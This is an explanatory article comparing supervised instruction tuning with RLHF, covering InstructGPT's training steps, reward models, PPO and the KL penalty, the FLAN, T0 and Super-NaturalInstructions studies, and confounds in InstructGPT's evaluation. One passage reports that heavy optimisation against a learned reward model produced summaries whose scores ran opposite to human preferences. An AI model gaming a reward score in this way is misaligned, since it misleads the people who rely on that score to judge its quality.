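# Supervised instruction tuning, the superficial alignment hypothesis and the case for RLHF

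## How a language model is turned into an assistant

Supervised instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a language model to answer requests. Both are forms of post-training, the training after pretraining that shapes how a model responds. They start with a pretrained model (or base model), a neural network that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. For instruction tuning, developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers. For RLHF, they also collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and train the model to produce the kind of answers people prefer.

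RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI trained with it and released in November 2022. In 2023 LIMA, an experiment with 1,000 demonstrations, popularized a rival view called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining teaches a model almost everything and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with users. If that is right, a small set of good demonstrations should produce most of the benefit of alignment, and the rest of RLHF adds expense for little gain.

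### Why a pretrained model continues text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The training text is mostly web pages, and nothing in the procedure marks one passage as a request and the next as its answer.

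OpenAI's post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, shows how two models responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model from 2020, produced four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, gave an answer that began "People went to the moon".

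GPT-3's output is quite good as a prediction, because the prompt could easily appear on a web page in a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in much the same way in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at the pattern that would follow if the prompt were text on a random web page.

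Even so, a base model often has the ability to answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. They print an output that lists four multiple-choice options and no answer, but add that GPT-3 did answer about half the time. Users could also get answers more often by putting a few example requests and answers before their own request. Post-training has to make a response the model can already produce its usual one. Larger base models still need this training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a sample from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a far stronger model than GPT-3, which correctly completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 and then runs on into unrelated scraps of web text.

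### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest remedy keeps the training procedure and changes the text. People write demonstrations, and the developers continue training the pretrained model on them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and when the demonstrations cover many tasks phrased as instructions it is also instruction tuning. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the demonstrated tokens:

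L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstrated answer, and P is the probability the model gives that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The loss is the same as in pretraining except that, as Lambert explains, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict what users will ask.

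Suppose that a labeller's demonstration for the moon prompt begins "People went to", that each word is one token, and that the pretrained model gives the three words probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 (the numbers are invented). The words add 3.00, 0.69 and 0.22 to the loss, for a total of 3.91. Most of that comes from the first word, because the model still gives a higher probability to starting another exercise at that point. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. If the probabilities rise to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss on these words falls to 1.24. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, raising the probability of "People" lowers the combined probability of "Explain" and the other candidates by the same amount.

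The loss measures agreement with one written answer, which is not quite the same as quality. An equally good explanation that opens with "Astronauts flew" gets no credit, and the training data contains no answers labeled "bad". Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples began to get worse after a single pass over their demonstrations, which is the usual sign to stop. They trained for 16 passes anyway because people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving.

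### The three steps of InstructGPT

The 2022 InstructGPT paper set out what became the standard form of RLHF for language models, though the method had been applied to them before. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models through OpenAI's API, and the rest came from the contractors.

**Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them exactly as above.

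**The reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine answers that the models themselves had written. A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it so that the number, its score for an answer, agreed with the rankings. For one comparison the loss is

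loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the score, y⁺ is the answer that the labeller preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. InstructGPT averages this over all the pairs from a prompt. Underneath lies the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which treats σ of the difference between two scores as the probability that a judge prefers the first item. Lambert calls it a useful approximation of human preferences and no law of nature.

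For the moon prompt, the supervised model might write two answers. The first tells the child that people flew to the moon in a rocket, walked about and came home. The second is accurate but uses its few sentences to describe the rocket's stages. The labeller prefers the first. If the reward model scores them at 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1.0, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller chosen the second answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have raised the second score and lowered the first. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

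The last step, reinforcement learning, uses about 31,000 prompts and no human-written answers. The model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In outline, a separate network predicts the reward an answer will get, and PPO raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the actual reward is higher than predicted and lowers it if the reward is lower. PPO also limits each update. With InstructGPT's setting, once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value when the model wrote the answer, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves PPO's objective.

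PPO does not maximise the bare score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI work on summaries whose method InstructGPT follows, write the full reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own answers, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so researchers call this a KL penalty.

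Suppose that partway through PPO, the model writes a new answer about the moon that scores 2.0. Its log ratio is 3, so the answer is now about 20 times as likely as it was under the supervised model. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 1.7. A stranger answer with a score of 2.1 and a log ratio of 8 would be left with only 1.3, so PPO would favour the first. InstructGPT used a much weaker penalty, with β at 0.02.

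Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores can be trusted. They also tested the effect of weakening the penalty by training summarisation models against the same reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

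InstructGPT's full objective has one more term, which rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because PPO without it lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks.

Given the same prompt, supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards one text that a person wrote. In RLHF the model writes its own answers, which researchers call on-policy data and which can include answers that no labeller would have thought of writing. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to a score for the whole answer.

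### What is in dispute

RLHF as developers practise it includes a supervised stage, so the dispute is about what the later stages add. In InstructGPT, a supervised model was the starting point for PPO and the fixed reference in the penalty, and supervised models wrote most of the answers that the contractors ranked. Lambert states that modern RLHF-trained models always go through instruction tuning first. The supervised stage has not shrunk. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, starts with about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, and then moves on to about a million preference pairs. Many recipes have since replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, but these recipes also usually start from a supervised model.

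The effects of supervised tuning and RLHF are hard to separate even within InstructGPT. The supervised baseline was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, and the researchers chose its final version by its reward model score, so the human comparisons used to train the reward model had already influenced it somewhat. PPO started from a different supervised model, trained for two passes over the demonstrations with some pretraining text mixed in. A gap between the baseline and the finished InstructGPT therefore does not measure the effect of PPO alone.

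People who argue about RLHF tend to run three questions together, and they need different evidence.

One question is whether demonstrations suffice for a usable assistant. Researchers can test this by training a supervised model and having people judge whether it does the job, without comparing it to an RLHF model. OpenAI's early description of its own procedure gave reason to expect that demonstrations would suffice. It said the procedure, including RLHF, "unlocked" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so had little room to teach anything new. That reasoning covers RLHF too, so the belief that a model's capabilities come mostly from pretraining does not by itself favour either method.

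Showing that training on demonstrations can produce a usable assistant does not show that it matches RLHF, because a usable assistant can still lose most comparisons with a better one. The second claim is harder to establish, since a fair test must start both methods from the same pretrained model and give them roughly equal human labour and computing. Early comparisons did not meet this standard. Stiennon and colleagues say their data was too expensive for them to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the supervised baseline. In InstructGPT, the final training of the largest model took about 12 times as much computing as its supervised baseline, and the contractors' rankings covered more than twice as many prompts as their demonstrations. If RLHF wins under such conditions, the reason may be the method or the extra labour and computing.

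Companies may have had good reasons for settling on RLHF that no experiment had tested, so explaining the choice requires historical evidence. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT, people commonly said "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", especially in open-source groups that could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that preference data cost. He says the companies that embraced RLHF early ended up winning. He has trained many such models and knows the period first-hand, but those companies also differed from the doubters in money, staff and pretrained models, so it is unclear whether RLHF or one of these other differences explains their success.

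## Instruction tuning tested on unseen tasks: FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

Between 2021 and early 2023, several research groups tested how well a model can perform when trained on demonstrations alone. They reworded existing natural language processing (NLP) datasets as instructions, wrote few new answers and collected no comparisons. Each dataset contains many examples of one task, with a known answer to each. In natural language inference, for instance, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. A template turns an example into a request such as "The shop sold its last umbrella at noon. Does it follow that it had umbrellas at one o'clock?", and the demonstrated answer is "no".

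The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on some tasks and tested it on others. A model fine-tuned on film reviews may do well on new film reviews because it has learned that one task. If it also does well at natural language inference without having been trained on it, it must have learned something more general from the fine-tuning.

The models below are obsolete, and their scores matter here only for what they reveal about the training.

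### The held-out-task design

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, defined the problem formally. Each task t has an instruction Iₜ and a set of inputs x with correct outputs y. The model M should produce

M(Iₜ, x) = y

for tasks that do not appear in its fine-tuning data. Ordinary supervised learning asks for less, since it tests a model on new inputs from a task it has practised.

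Mishra and colleagues built their dataset, Natural Instructions, from the guidelines that researchers had written for the crowd workers who created nine earlier datasets. They split the guidelines into single steps, such as writing a question about a passage or inventing a wrong answer, which gave them 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. They fine-tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. BART scored 32 when it was given the instructions in training and testing, and 13 without them. Models trained directly on the test tasks averaged 66.

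Some of that gain is unsurprising, because a bare passage doesn't indicate whether the model should ask a question about it or answer one. On classification tasks, BART without instructions scored 0. Better evidence comes from adding training tasks, which raised BART's score on unseen tasks when it was given instructions but made no real difference when it wasn't.

Mishra and colleagues also reported that BART beat GPT-3 by 32 to 24, although GPT-3 is over a thousand times larger. They did not fine-tune GPT-3. When they removed the examples of wrong answers from the instructions, GPT-3 beat BART by 44 to 35.

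### FLAN and the effect of instructions

In September 2021, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google applied the design to a far larger model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters, and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters of similar tasks, such as translation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so the model also learned to write film reviews from a dataset for judging their sentiment. Fine-tuning took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

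Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters of datasets, because if they had held out only one, another dataset in the training mixture might have contained nearly the same task. To test natural language inference, they removed every inference dataset from training. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, since judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to inference. They had to fine-tune a separate model for each cluster they tested.

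FLAN outscored GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both models were zero-shot, with no solved examples in their prompts. It also beat few-shot GPT-3, whose prompts included solved examples, on 10 datasets. Both counts use whichever FLAN template did best on a development set. Because FLAN and GPT-3 were pretrained differently, comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT, which had the same pretraining, better isolates the effect of instruction tuning. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on most datasets, although LaMDA-PT was given the prompts designed for GPT-3 because it performed poorly with plain instructions.

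To find out where the gain came from, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, which contributed almost nothing, and was still rising at seven. They added the clusters in a fixed order, so the experiment does not show which helped most.

The FLAN researchers also fine-tuned the model on the same data without instructions. One version used only inputs and outputs, and another began each input with a label naming the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen tasks, so FLAN's results depend on the instructions and not only on training across many tasks.

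The effect of instruction tuning also depended on model size. It improved performance on unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse for the three smaller models, the largest of which had 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

Even at full size, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of the seven test datasets that covered commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). Many such tasks take the form of an unfinished sentence. Wei and colleagues point out that pretraining already teaches a model to finish sentences, which makes an instruction redundant. This fits the idea that instruction tuning mostly helps a model recognise what it has been asked to do, although seven datasets are limited evidence.

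### Small models and varied prompts

A month after FLAN, a large collaboration of universities and companies released T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021). T0, which cast doubt on the finding about size, was built from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an encoder-decoder model in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. Most of T5's pretraining consisted of filling in missing pieces of text. The team held out four types of task at once: inference, coreference, sentence completion, and choosing the right sense of a word.

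Thirty-six people from 24 institutions wrote the prompts in response to an open call to researchers. The collection, called the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The organisers encouraged variety. For example, in one prompt for spotting paraphrases, the writer claims to be an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether two questions can be merged.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score over all prompts rather than its score on the best one. The comparison probably favored GPT-3. Its published accuracy on RTE, an inference dataset, was 63.5%, but Sanh and colleagues got 58.8% with the same prompt and a median of 53%, close to guessing, across nine others. They also tested T0 and two versions trained on more datasets on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection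 of unusual tests written by many contributors. On 13 of them, at least one of the three beat all of the untuned models in the comparison.

Prompt variety helped T0. Training with a single prompt per dataset already improved it a good deal. Using an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset raised the median score on 8 of the 11 test datasets and made the score less sensitive to the wording of the test prompt on 7. By contrast, Wei and colleagues had found that extra templates made almost no difference to FLAN.

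Multitask training also improved a T0 model with 3 billion parameters, well below the size at which it had harmed FLAN. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's different architecture and pretraining or their more varied prompts might explain the difference, but they did not test either explanation. Instruction tuning therefore does not always harm small models, and the damage seen in FLAN may have been specific to Google's model or its templates.

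T0 did worse than GPT-3 on two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande, both of which involve completing text. Sanh and colleagues retested T0 on them without instructions to check the explanation given for FLAN's weakness. The median score on HellaSwag rose from 34% to 58%, as the explanation predicts, but the median on Winogrande barely changed.

### More tasks, more examples or a larger model

By April 2022, Wang, Mishra and colleagues had assembled a much larger collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. The 88 contributors were NLP practitioners who answered a public call and students who took part for a course. Every task follows the same schema, with a definition and both correct and incorrect examples, each briefly explained. The definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's instructions. Other contributors reviewed each task,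 usually over four to six rounds.

Wang and colleagues used the collection to train Tk-Instruct, another T5 model with 11 billion parameters. They held out 12 categories of task for testing and excluded from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. This left 757 English tasks for training and 119 for testing. The test was also stricter than those in the earlier studies because Tk-Instruct had to write out its answers. On classification tasks, the earlier studies had compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers and counted the most probable as its choice, so the model could not fail by writing something else.

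Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 ROUGE-L on the English test tasks, ahead of InstructGPT, though that comparison has complications. Untuned T5 scored 30.2, and T5 trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3. T0 scored only 32.3, barely better than untuned T5 and not far above the 28.5 that comes from copying the answer of a solved example. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were too different in style from the prompts T0 had seen. A model can apparently learn to handle new tasks in a familiar style of prompt and still struggle when the style changes.

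Wang and colleagues then used a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version to measure the effect of more training data. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score by about the same number of points, up to all 757 tasks. Adding examples of each task helped much less, and the score stopped improving at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 in total. More examples should have kept helping if the model were mainly learning the individual tasks, so it was more likely learning to use instructions, for which variety matters more than repetition.

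Scores also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and training on more tasks could make up for using a smaller model. T5-large scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, almost matching the 48.4 that the larger 3-billion-parameter model reached with 128 tasks.

In October 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google combined FLAN, T0's prompts and Super-NaturalInstructions with further data on dialogue, programming and reasoning. They fine-tuned the 540-billion-parameter PaLM and several sizes of T5 on this mixture to produce Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) released the mixture of 1,836 tasks and tested its components on T5 with 3 billion parameters. Because they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on each collection, the differences in their results come from the fine-tuning.

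The table gives some of their zero-shot scores. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench Hard contains 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people. For the scores in the last column, the model had to reason step by step before answering.

| Training data | MMLU | BIG-bench Hard | BIG-bench Hard with worked reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Flan Collection | 50.3 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
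| Without worked reasoning | 47.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 18.4 | 15.7 |
| FLAN (2021) only | 41.4 | 28.1 | 26.0 |
| P3 only | 46.1 | 26.0 | 23.4 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions only | 35.6 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

In worked reasoning, also called chain of thought, the demonstrated answer includes the intermediate steps. Leaving these demonstrations out nearly halved the score in the last column and also lowered scores on questions the model answered directly. The full collection did best on MMLU, but the original FLAN data scored slightly higher on BIG-bench Hard without reasoning. Longpre and colleagues also found that mixing in prompts with solved examples improved performance on prompts without them, although they had expected a trade-off.

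Longpre and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the number of tasks. For every T5 model except the smallest, MMLU scores kept rising up to the full 1,836 tasks, again roughly with the logarithm of the number. But larger collections did not always contribute more. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied about 1,550 of the tasks, yet removing it from an equally weighted mixture lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing the far fewer tasks that came only from T0's collection lowered it to 44.7. They warn against expecting more gains from tasks beyond 1,800 without attention to their diversity and quality.

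### Where the data went

Developers of open models kept using the FLAN data after they had stopped using the models trained on it, but it became a smaller part of their mixtures. *DynamixSFT* (2025) reports that FLAN provides about 100,000 of the 320,000 examples in the Allen Institute for AI's supervised mixture for Tülu 2, and 89,000 of the 930,000 for its successor, Tülu 3. For Olmo 3, which the institute released in late 2025, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives about 90,000 of 2.1 million. FLAN's share fell from nearly a third to about 4%, while the number of FLAN examples hardly changed.

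Much of the newer data comes from distillation, in which one model learns from answers that another has written. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes keeping existing answers written by people or leading models, and using OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer most of the remaining prompts. *Puro-2B* (2026), an account of training a small model for less than $5,090, still includes FLAN among its sources of supervised data.

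Developers have also used the tasks in other stages of training. Olmo 3's developers turned some of them into about 16,000 preference pairs for DPO. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, was trained on them before post-training, in an added stage called mid-training that continues pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) puts the FLAN data available for that stage at 17 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that its developers kept such data out of the main pretraining run because there is usually too little of it to matter at that scale, and because it tends to have an "outsized impact on evaluation results", which makes other data harder to assess.

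This makes it harder to interpret later experiments on how little data alignment needs. Mid-training of this kind already exposes a base model to many instructions with answers. If a small set of demonstrations then turns that model into a good assistant, ordinary web text cannot fully explain the result.

### Checkable answers and open-ended ones

These experiments are strong evidence that supervised training on some tasks improves performance on others. The result holds for several models and task collections, and comparisons with untuned versions of the same model rule out better pretraining as the explanation. But the experiments do not show that the models learned the new tasks from the instruction data, because "unseen" means only unseen in fine-tuning. As Sanh and colleagues note, the web has many pages of trivia questions with answers, which amount to direct training in question answering.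 A model may have learned a task in pretraining and needed only to recognise the request.

The design works because the answers are easy to check, but this limits what it can measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lean towards short answers. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the FLAN tasks in Olmo 3's preference data, where preferred answers average 68 tokens, compared with 383 for general chat.

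Longer answers are harder to score automatically. In its common form, ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and computes

ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) / (words in the output + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference answer about the moon landing is "People went to the moon in a rocket." The output "Astronauts flew there in a spaceship" shares only "in a" with it and scores 4/14, or 29 on the 100-point scale. "People went to the sun in a rocket" shares seven words and scores 14/16, or 88. This rarely matters for tasks with one short correct answer, but when a request has many good answers, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one.

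Wang and colleagues had crowd workers compare Tk-Instruct's outputs with the datasets' own answers. The workers judged the outputs at least as good 77% of the time, and across the models tested, their judgements closely tracked ROUGE-L. But the datasets' answers are a modest standard for an assistant, because the datasets' creators wrote them to record a correct label or a short piece of text. Matching them doesn't show that a model can explain something well to a child or write a letter that someone would want to send.

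Longpre and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that training on human feedback had given strong results on open-ended tasks but somewhat worsened performance on traditional NLP tasks. They also cited Chung and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning alone made human raters like a model's answers to open-ended requests more. They said it was still an open question how much instruction tuning could achieve without expensive human-written answers or ratings.

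## The first comparisons of RLHF with supervised training, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI first compared RLHF with supervised training on a single open-ended task, summarising Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised models to imitate the summaries that users had written of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons from paid labellers and applied RLHF. Labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the users' own 61% of the time, but preferred those of a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time.

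The supervised models had learned to imitate text that Reddit users considered good enough, while the comparisons reflected the preferences of the labellers, who also judged the results. The study had no equivalent demonstrations from the labellers, so its results cannot be used to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of better data. The same problem came up in 2022, when OpenAI applied the method to a wide range of requests.

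### InstructGPT's results

The 40 or so contractors who had written demonstrations and ranked answers for InstructGPT also judged the finished models. For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from customers whose requests did not appear in the training data. Their invented examples of such prompts include a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career and another for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

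The contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, and they used the one that got the highest score from the reward model.

The most widely quoted result is that contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. It shows that post-training can matter more than a hundredfold increase in size. But InstructGPT had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and PPO, and GPT-3 through neither, so the result does not show which method works better.

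The supervised baseline, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone, is more useful here. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often contractors preferred each of their other models to this baseline. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of reworded NLP datasets, and contractors preferred these versions to the baseline 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78% of the time and the T0 version 79%.

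### How much of the gap came from the data

The supervised baseline, trained without reinforcement learning, also beat the FLAN and T0 versions, so the last two figures do not by themselves show that RLHF is better than instruction tuning. These three supervised models started from the same GPT-3 and learned from demonstrations with the same loss, so they differed mainly in their data.

The baseline won about 70% of comparisons with the FLAN version and 73% with the T0 version. Ouyang and colleagues describe FLAN and T0 as "slightly worse" than the baseline, but these margins are nearly as large as InstructGPT's margin over the baseline.

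The Bradley-Terry model, on which the reward model's loss is based, gives a rough way to put the margins on one scale, because under it odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The baseline's odds against FLAN were 70.2 to 29.8, or 2.4 to 1, and InstructGPT's odds against the baseline were 73.4 to 26.6, or 2.8 to 1. Multiplying the unrounded odds gives InstructGPT odds of about 6.5 to 1 against FLAN, a win rate of 87%. By this estimate, replacing FLAN's data with OpenAI's demonstrations accounts for a little under half of InstructGPT's lead over FLAN, and the move from demonstrations to PPO accounts for the rest. For T0, the split is almost exactly even.

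The split is approximate because the margins do not combine exactly as modeled. InstructGPT's measured win rate against FLAN was 78%, not the predicted 87%. Still, a large part of the lead existed before reinforcement learning began.

OpenAI trained the FLAN and T0 versions on about 900,000 examples each, roughly 70 times as many as the baseline had, so a shortage of examples does not explain why they lost. For FLAN, the reward model's score stopped improving after the first 400,000. Both versions still did only about as well as the untuned GPT-3 with its well-chosen prompt.

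Ouyang and colleagues offer two reasons. First, NLP researchers build datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training a model to choose between "yes" and "no" does little to prepare it to write the story about the bear and the seal. Second, the inputs in public datasets are less varied than real users' requests, even for the same type of task.

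Both reasons are plausible, but OpenAI ran no experiment that changed only the mix of tasks or only the variety of inputs. A third difference, which the researchers do not discuss as a possible reason, is that the contractors who judged the answers belonged to the team that had written OpenAI's demonstrations. The baseline had therefore learned from that team's idea of a good answer, while FLAN and T0 had learned from other people's datasets.

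### What changed between the baseline and PPO

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the baseline is the paper's best evidence for RLHF itself. Some of that margin may come from the extra human labour in the rankings, which produced at least about 200,000 pairs before the researchers discarded ties. OpenAI did not train a second baseline on the extra demonstrations that contractors could have written in the same hours, so nobody can say how much of the win rate the added labour would have produced on its own.

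The sources of the prompts were also very different, as Ouyang and colleagues record in an appendix:

| Training data | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts the baseline trained on, whereas all of the PPO prompts came from customers, as did the test prompts. PPO therefore trained the model on the same kind of request as the test, which the baseline's training mostly lacked. The baseline had the same advantage over FLAN.

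The contractors' data also contained fewer distinct instructions than prompts. Early in the project, contractors often wrote one instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, with several solved examples. OpenAI then made several training prompts from it by changing which examples appeared. Many of these prompts look much more like FLAN's than like a customer's request for a story.

Their answers were short as well. The median demonstration had 18 tokens for contractors' prompts, compared with 39 for customers' prompts. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model how long its answers should be, so the baseline may have learned to answer open-ended requests too briefly. There is a hint of this in a separate test, in which models had to continue potentially offensive sentences politely. The supervised baseline produced the least toxic text, but raters liked its output least, and Ouyang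 and colleagues suggest that its responses may have been very short or degenerate. If brevity also lowered its ratings on customers' prompts, longer demonstrations might have recovered some of the loss.

The difference in compute is easier to dismiss. OpenAI reports compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, training the supervised baseline took 4.9, and training InstructGPT took 60. Part of the 60 went to further training on pretraining text rather than reinforcement learning, with eight pieces of text for each answer InstructGPT generated. More compute would probably not have helped the baseline much without more data, because the researchers had already searched for the best number of passes over the demonstrations.

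The separate supervised model from which PPO started does not seem to explain the gap either. The researchers tried starting models trained with one or two passes over the demonstrations and different amounts of pretraining text, and the choice had little effect on the finished models' ratings. The KL penalty had a larger effect, and ratings were poor both when the researchers removed it and when they made it 100 times stronger.

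One result suggests that PPO changed more than the style of the answers. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model can score well on truth alone by declining to answer, so Ouyang and colleagues, who used an automatic judge, also counted answers that were both true and informative. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, GPT-3 gave such answers to 25% of questions, the supervised baseline to 27% and InstructGPT to 69%. However, two of the test's creators pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains of the PPO models. When people judged the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small, though statistically significant.

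PPO, extra rankings and better-matched prompts together produced a clearly better assistant than OpenAI's demonstrations alone. How much PPO contributed remains uncertain, because the difference in prompts confounds the comparison at least as seriously as the difference in the number of labels. A fairer baseline would have used thousands more demonstrations, all written for customers' prompts.

### Raters, prompts and checkpoints

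The choice of raters may also bias the comparison. If the same 40 contractors rank answers during training and then judge the finished models, a high win rate may only mean that the model has learned their preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues anticipated this and hired a second group, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test that the first group passed. They report that this group ranked the models similarly and strongly preferred every InstructGPT model to GPT-3. They also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. These models predicted preferences correctly 72.4% of the time for contractors whose rankings were in the training data, and 69.6% of the time for the group left out. The small drop indicates that the models had mostly learned preferences that the contractors shared.

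This is a good reply to the worry about individual taste, but a less complete defence of PPO against supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues' numbers for the main comparison come from the original contractors, and their discussion of the new group concerns GPT-3, which the supervised baseline also beat. Both groups came from Upwork and Scale AI, so they could share tastes that OpenAI's customers do not. The raters also had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone.

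However, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT therefore won under somewhat different instructions from those used to train its reward model.

The test prompts favoured models trained to follow instructions, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also tested prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These prompts more often gave a pattern or an opening to continue. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

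OpenAI chose among saved copies of the FLAN and T0 versions by reward model score, as it had for the supervised baseline. This probably helped the supervised models rather than PPO, because contractors would judge the models and the reward model predicted their preferences better than the ordinary loss did.
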